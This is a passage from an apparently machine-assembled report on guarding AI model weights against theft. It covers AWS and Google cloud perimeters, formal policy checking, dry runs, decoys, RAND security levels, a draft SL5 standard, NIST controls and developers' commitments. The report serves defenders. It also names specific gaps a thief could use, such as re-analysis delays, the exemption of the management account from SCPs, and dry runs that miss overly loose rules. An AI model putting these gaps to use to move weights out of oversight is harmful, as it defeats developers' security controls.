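Now suppose an administrator copies in a test that the identifier is present, taken from a policy for actions that never supply one. The deny becomes (a = write) ∧ e ∧ (o ≠ ours), and the solver finds a write with no identifier as a solution. A write has no identifier when the destination bucket's account belongs to no organisation, as with the engineer's private bucket B. A trial copy to a business partner's bucket would probably not have revealed the mistake, because a partner is likely to have an organisation and the faulty policy would still refuse the copy.

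### What "no such request" proves

The answer covers every combination of values, including those that no tester would think to try. For the text of the policies, this overcomes Anderson's objection to tiger teams. It still depends on several assumptions:

- The translation and the solver are correct. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and accepts the first answer, so an error in one of them could produce a false proof.
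- The query includes the right policies. SCPs don't bind the management account or service-linked roles, so a proof that relies on an SCP doesn't apply to them.
- AWS attaches the correct organisation identifier to each request, and the service that receives the request obeys the policies.
- One request is enough to describe the danger. A permitted copy to a supplier, followed by the supplier's copy to a stranger, needs a different query.

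Zelkova returns "unknown" if it can't handle a construct or runs out of time, and a security team should treat that as a failed check. Wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so some questions may take too long to answer. But Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of one million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. AWS services were already calling it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day.

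### Policies that work together

A request may involve policies on the principal, the resource and the organisation, and checking each one separately can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in account 111 and a bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy grants access to account 111 but doesn't mention Ace, and Ace's own policy allows it to read the bucket. AWS permits the read because account 111 has passed its access on to Ace. A tool that only looked for Ace in the bucket's policy would wrongly report that AWS denies the read.

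Their tool combines Zelkova's formulas and models this delegation explicitly. The team compared it with the real authorisation engine on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, and the results matched every time. The tests also revealed two unusual cases missing from AWS's public documentation, so a customer who modelled AWS's rules from that documentation could have proved something false. The tool answers 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds and handles about two million a week.

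Amazon uses it to check that proposed changes to its own SCPs don't permit access that should never be allowed or block access that applications need. A developer would want both checks before editing the perimeter around its weights.

AWS customers can use IAM Access Analyzer, a service built on Zelkova. Its external findings show which resources someone outside the account or organisation can reach. Since June 2025, according to AWS (2025), its internal findings have also shown which of the organisation's own users and roles can reach selected storage buckets and databases, taking SCPs and resource control policies (RCPs) into account. A developer can use these internal findings to check that only the expected identities can read the weights.

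AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* lists some of the analyser's limits. It doesn't report access by AWS's own service principals, and it can't produce internal findings for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. It may take 30 minutes to re-examine a resource after someone changes its policy, and up to 24 hours after a change to an RCP. Model weights could be copied out during either delay, since a terabyte can be transferred in 13 minutes.

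Both kinds of finding concern access to the customer's own resources, so they do not answer the query above about where the customer's identities can write. A developer could use the published translation to write that query for a public solver, but would then have to test its own model of AWS's rules.

Newer research goes beyond yes-or-no checks. *CloudFix* (2025) combines a language model with a solver to repair faulty AWS policies. The solver matters because a repair that gets a blocked job running again could also open the perimeter. In *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)*, Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati (2026) built a graph of which internet-connected devices can send messages to which others under AWS policies, then searched it for indirect routes between devices that should be separate. They assume that AWS is trustworthy and enforces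 the policies. Their method could in principle also find a route for copying model weights out in two steps through a supplier's account.

### Evidence that AWS enforces the policies

AWS has published unusually strong evidence about the software that makes its access decisions. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how Amazon spent four years replacing that software with a version mathematically proved correct. Engineers wrote a precise specification, proved 52 properties of it, such as that a deny always overrides an allow, and then proved that the new code follows the specification. AWS put the new engine into service in early 2024, and services call it a billion times a second.

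The code is 2,751 lines long in the language the team used for the proofs, and the specification and proof add another 11,570 lines. The code comes close to Anderson's ideal of a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, although the proof assumes that some standard Java libraries behave as described.

A proof is only as good as its specification, so before the launch AWS also ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests. This revealed unusual cases where the specification was wrong. After eight versions, the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests. This agreement is very strong evidence that the new engine behaves like the old one, but somewhat weaker evidence that both behave as customers expect.

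Each AWS service also has to call the engine, and the proof can't show that every service does so for every request or gives the engine the right facts about the target. The Bedrock fault began in December 2025, almost two years after AWS introduced the proved engine.

Customers can't close this gap by reading the code. Barnett and colleagues note that the engine's internals are closed-source, and the engine is only one part of the software that handles a request. Even if AWS published all of that software, customers couldn't directly confirm that AWS's machines were running the published version, and AWS could later change what they run.

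### Trial runs before enforcement

Administrators also need to know whether a new perimeter will stop legitimate work. In Google's dry-run mode, the perimeter logs requests that break the proposed rules but doesn't block them. Google Cloud's *Best practices for enabling VPC Service Controls* recommends starting with a dry-run perimeter that contains all the intended projects and restricts every supported service, then collecting the logs in one place for analysis.

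For a large company this can take years. *Beyond the Perimeter*, a June 2026 talk at fwd:cloudsec, describes a multi-year project in which the speakers had to deal with millions of error logs and hidden dependencies on Google-managed services.

A dry run finds only rules that are too strict, not ones that are too loose. Google Cloud's *Dry run mode for service perimeters* explains that Google logs a request only if the enforced rules allow it and the proposed rules would refuse it. A proposed egress rule that lets any identity write anywhere therefore produces no warnings. An empty log is a reason to enforce a perimeter only if someone has also checked its exceptions.

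Dry-run mode has other limits. It doesn't apply to access levels, so to test a change to one, an administrator has to create a new access level and try that instead. It also doesn't show what will break when machines switch to the restricted address range. One command enforces every modified dry-run configuration at once, which could include a colleague's unfinished work. Google Cloud's *Manage dry run configurations* adds that changes to a perimeter can take up to 30 minutes to come into effect.

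Google Cloud suggests that customers who can't resolve all the problems can leave a perimeter in dry-run mode and watch for signs of theft. This is a poor choice for model weights, because the log would record a copy that had already succeeded.

#### Violation reports and recommendations

Once a perimeter is in force, administrators have to work out why it refused particular requests. Google's violation dashboard, generally available since July 2025, shows refusals across the whole organisation. The violation analyser, generally available since December 2025, takes the identifier from an error message and reports who made the request, what it targeted and which rule blocked it. *Google Cloud adds VPC security tools for BlackLine* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes BlackLine, a maker of financial software, as saying that this saves its staff from writing database queries to search the logs.

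According to Google Cloud, the analyser evaluates a request under the conditions at the time of the diagnosis. If someone has changed the rules since the refusal, the report may not explain what happened. An investigator looking into an attempted theft should therefore keep a record of past rules as well as the logs.

Google's perimeter recommender, in preview since 13 August 2026, looks for weak settings without waiting for a refused request. Google Cloud lists three:

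| Weak setting | Recommended repair |
|---|---|
| A project uses sensitive services, such as Cloud Storage, outside any perimeter | Add the project to a perimeter |
| A perimeter doesn't limit which services its machines can reach | Turn on the limit and allow only what the jobs need |
| Machines can reach a service that the perimeter doesn't restrict | Make the two lists match |

The recommender chooses which services to flag by how often the customer has used them, so it might miss an archive of old weights that nobody has opened for months. Its list also omits overly broad egress rules, which the developer has to review separately.

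#### AWS and Azure counterparts

On AWS, customers can try a policy on a few accounts first. They can also turn on CloudTrail's network activity events, which record requests through private endpoints. Administrators have to turn these on separately for each service. Wiz's *How to use the new CloudTrail network activity events for AWS VPC* recommends logging at least the refused requests, because they can reveal intruders who try to use unapproved identities or resources.

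Azure's nearest equivalent to a dry run is transition mode. According to Microsoft, one of its log categories records outbound requests that the perimeter rules would have refused but the resource's own settings allowed. A developer can use these entries to find destinations that a storage account still needs. Azure also logs traffic through private endpoints in both modes, so the developer has a record of reads that the perimeter doesn't check. Microsoft warns that transition mode does not secure a resource and that attackers may exploit the gap, so customers should move to enforced mode as soon as possible.

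### Planned copies, decoys and alerts

A developer can test enforcement from outside by trying to steal a worthless file. It opens an account that isn't part of its organisation, creates a bucket there and puts a file of random numbers next to the real weights. A test identity receives every ordinary permission that the copy needs. The test then has two parts:

1. The identity copies the file to another bucket inside the perimeter. This should succeed.
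2. The identity copies the file to the outside bucket. This should fail, and the log should give the perimeter as the reason.

Without the successful copy, a missing permission or a mistyped name could explain the refusal. The developer should repeat the test with the outside account's own credentials, from other networks, through other services and over an ordinary internet connection to a server it controls. It should also use one outside account that belongs to an organisation and one that doesn't, which would catch the faulty SCP described above. Four identities, five networks and ten services make 200 combinations, few enough for a program to try every night and after each change to the rules.

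If the cloud provider refuses a test copy to an outside account, that is evidence only about the route the developer tried. A policy proof covers every request, but it assumes that the provider enforces the policy as written. Test copies complement the proof by checking that assumption one request at a time. For untested routes, the developer has to rely on the provider's assurance that it enforces the policy.

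Decoys can reveal a thief who is looking for such a route. A decoy might be a bucket with the name of an unreleased model and nothing valuable in it, or a login that no program uses. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, a single attempt to use it justifies an investigation. Decoys work best against an intruder or a hijacked program that has to search for the weights. They are less likely to catch an engineer who works with the weights every day and already knows which bucket is real.

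The developer also needs an alert whenever someone weakens the perimeter, even if the change went through the usual approval. Google Cloud says it can detect such changes and report which account made the change, which perimeter it affected and what changed. The alert should go to someone who can't edit the perimeter and trigger a new round of planned copies.

### How many organisations have a perimeter

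Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) measured the use of data perimeters on AWS among thousands of organisations, all customers of the monitoring company. It found that 55% had one in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. Most relied on policies for individual buckets:

| Where the organisation tests perimeter conditions | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Private endpoint policies | 13% | 19% |
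| SCPs | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| RCPs | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Datadog used a broad definition of a data perimeter, counting any policy that tested at least one of a list of condition keys, including the caller's network address. A bucket policy that admits only the office network therefore counts, although it doesn't restrict where the data goes next. An organisation-wide ban on writing to outside accounts needs an SCP, so at most 2.3% of the sample had such a ban that Datadog could detect.

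More worryingly, Datadog found in 2026 that 14% of organisations, up from 9%, ran virtual machines in their management account, where SCPs and RCPs don't apply.

The figures can't show how well any AI company protects its models, because companies that pay for security monitoring are probably more careful than average, and a developer with valuable weights may be more careful still. They also cover only AWS, and they measure how many organisations have perimeter rules, not how many of those rules contain mistakes.

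## What published security standards for model weights require

Published standards set out how much protection model weights need by describing an attacker and listing measures that should stop it. Few mention cloud perimeters, so a developer has to work out which requirements a perimeter would meet.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels (SLs) by the attacker each should withstand. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has the measures for SL1 and SL2.

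| Level | Attacker | Main measures against copying |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encryption, limited access and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate-effort or untargeted attacks | Weights on servers only; controls on copies within the company |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central stores; interfaces that resist copying |
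| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Physically separate storage; limits on output built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or devices that can't output the weights |

The engineer in the two-bucket example is an SL3 attacker. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Some developers may not have met even SL2. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

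At SL3, researchers can't make their own copies of the weights or read the files directly. They have to use one of three kinds of interface:

- software that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as a program that accepts text and returns only the model's answer
- an environment in which researchers can run any code on the weights, but which limits total output, for example to less than 1% of the weights' size per year
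- an isolated network in a room where security staff keep out storage devices

RAND proposes that at most 100 people have output-limited access, at most 50 have access to the isolated network and at most 20 be able to make full copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would also have to approve each full copy.

The output limit has to apply to all users combined. RAND suggests a quota of 1 GB per researcher per month and uses 50 accounts as an example. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to take out a 1 TB model. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could take 600 GB in a year, which is 60% of the model and far more than the suggested 1%. RAND also advises developers to assume that a useful copy may be only a tenth of the model's size, and the intruder could take that much in two months.

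At SL4, the limit applies to every connection, and hardware such as low-capacity cables enforces it. RAND suggests a total of 5% of the weights' size per year but says the figure needs more research. For a 1 TB model, 5% per year is about 1.6 kB per second. The serving machine in the earlier example, which sends a total of 20 kB per second to 100 people, could serve about eight people under this limit.

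Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were very effective and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the arithmetic, their effectiveness and the disruption they cause seem to depend on whether the machine serves the public.

### The highest level and a draft standard for it

For SL5, RAND offers two ways to store weights. One is a network with no outside connection. At most 50 GB may leave it each month, and several people must review each extraction first. The other is a tamperproof device modelled on the hardware security module, which uses an encryption key without revealing it. The device would answer questions and fine-tune the model but could not output the weights. RAND expected developers to serve customers from such devices but knew of none that existed, and in 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet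 possible to achieve.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for this level, published in March 2026 by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies. It assumes an attacker with resources comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

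Under the draft, all work on the most sensitive models takes place on a network with no external connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. The limit applies to every destination, unlike a perimeter, which checks where a copy is going. A malicious library could not get the weights out in a reasonable time even if every software check failed and nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a rate, and they note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. A developer could reduce that output by stripping a model's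 intermediate reasoning from its answers or by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave.

Under these rules, the network has no publicly accessible parts, so the developer couldn't serve customers from it. It is mainly intended for companies whose models do AI research internally. Any transfer too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this would make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

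Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach this level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends RAND's approach to research secrets. It points out that these secrets can't be isolated in one file as weights can, and that a short conversation may be enough to pass some of them on. Neither a perimeter nor an outbound limit would prevent that.

### NIST's controls on information flow

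The draft SL5 standard adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls and reproduces the text of several. AC-4, information flow enforcement, requires a system to enforce approved rules on where information may travel, which NIST contrasts with rules on who may access it. AC-4 therefore covers the decision that the permission checks in the two-bucket example left out.

Under AC-4, each organisation decides what those rules say. A developer could write a policy that weights may go only to storage it owns, and a perimeter would enforce that policy for the requests it checks. But a developer could also meet AC-4 with a policy that doesn't mention weights. Thiergart and colleagues use AC-4 for incoming data, which the company must screen for malicious content. They put the limit on outbound data under another control, SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent unauthorised removal of data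 and to test whether it can do so. The planned copies described earlier would be one such test.

AC-3(3), the mandatory access control entry, is stricter because the control itself bans passing information on, though an organisation can exempt named people or programs, such as the program that publishes weights to another cloud. NIST includes AC-4 in its standard sets of controls for moderate- and high-impact federal systems, but doesn't include AC-3(3) in any of them. A cloud service can therefore meet the usual US government requirements without mandatory access control.

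In August 2025, NIST proposed tailored sets of controls for AI systems, including one for AI developers. The SL5 draft has the same format but doesn't come from NIST.

### What developers have committed to

In October 2024, Anthropic described planned protections for model weights, including research tools that give no direct access to the weights, temporary access that a colleague has to approve, and decoy weights to reveal intruders. The plan included regular audits of cloud settings but no rule about who owns the destination of a copy. Anthropic listed such a rule in its February 2026 risk report, alongside its bandwidth controls.

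Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required less protection against insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to withstand. A perimeter is most useful against people who already have permission to read the weights, so a developer could have met ASL-3 without the protection a perimeter gives against the most capable of them.

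Anthropic now hopes and expects its measures to keep weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but it doesn't promise a particular level of protection against future attackers. It aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of its data centres. It also plans to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for insider threats. Anthropic describes such goals as public goals that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

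The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The framework leaves the choice of security mechanism open, so it neither requires nor excludes a cloud perimeter.

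OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for layered defences around its most capable models, including network segmentation, isolation of workloads and encryption. A data perimeter could fall under several of these general categories, but the framework doesn't specify a check on who owns the account that receives a copy of the weights.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed. For models that pose systemic risks, the code asks signatories to take these measures, among others, until they release the weights publicly:

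- keep a secure register of every device and location where they store weights
- prevent unauthorised copying to unmanaged devices, and raise an alert if it happens
- encrypt weights in storage and in transit
- limit which people and software have access, and audit that access at least every six months
- harden the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting their output

A signatory can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. The rule on copying is the closest to a data perimeter, but it refers to devices, and it is unclear whether a bucket in a private cloud account counts as an unmanaged device. The register would still have to include any such location that the company knew about.

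### Which requirements a perimeter meets

The table sorts the main requirements by what a developer would need to meet them. "Stated" means the document itself gives the answer, and "Inferred" means the author inferred it from how perimeters work.

| Requirement | Perimeter alone | Perimeter with network and administrative controls | Not met by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AC-4: enforce a rule against cloud copies to outside accounts | Inferred, for requests the perimeter checks | | |
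| NIST AC-3(3): people with access can't pass weights to anyone unauthorised | | Inferred | |
| NIST SC-7(10): prevent removal of data and test the defences | | Inferred | |
| EU code: register every copy and prevent copying to unmanaged devices | | Inferred | |
| RAND SL2: keep weights on servers, not laptops | | Inferred | |
| RAND SL3: a few central stores, with approval by several people for full copies | | Inferred | |
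| RAND SL3: interfaces that resist copying | | Inferred, if the developer limits total output | |
| RAND SL3: a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data | | | Stated for standard AWS |
| RAND SL4: physically separate storage | | | Stated, as a suspicion about standard cloud services |
| RAND SL4: limits on output built into hardware | | | Inferred |
| Draft SL5 standard: no external network connections | | | Inferred |

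The first column has only one requirement, which covers only part of what AC-4 can require. Meeting the requirements in the middle column depends on the developer's own work. For example, a perimeter doesn't stop a researcher from making more copies inside it. From SL4 upwards, the requirements concern buildings and hardware, which a cloud customer usually can't change.

### Whether a public cloud can reach the highest level

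RAND's recommendations restrict the use of public clouds even below SL5. At SL3, RAND asks for machines that the developer doesn't share with other organisations, and it bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A managed machine-learning platform may count as such a service. At SL4, any cloud solution must give the developer's hardware at least a room of its own. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the SL4 storage requirements, though a more specialised service might.

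Ordinary cloud regions also don't meet the draft SL5 standard's rules for staff access. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The staff of an ordinary region maintain hardware for thousands of customers and don't work under these restrictions.

The opposing argument is that large providers invest more in security than an AI developer could. AWS, for example, spent four years working to replace its access engine with a mathematically proved version. RAND accepts this argument for organisations at the lower levels, which gain many protections by using a cloud and are more likely to introduce flaws if they build their own systems. From SL3 upwards, however, RAND thinks it worthwhile for developers to build more systems of their own on top of established ones.

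Government practice also gives the providers some support, since commercial cloud providers can handle secret information for the US Department of Defense under a standard called IL6. According to the *SL5 Control Catalog*, work on SL5 starts from IL6. The draft SL5 standard, however, lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

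The investment argument is convincing for a provider's skills but not for its shared regions, because spending on software can't turn an internet-connected service into an isolated network. A provider could build a separate facility for one developer and operate it under the SL5 rules, with the provider's staff subject to the same clearances and escorts as the developer's. Experts disagree about whether even that would be enough. Some of those RAND consulted thought that the SL3 measures could stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.
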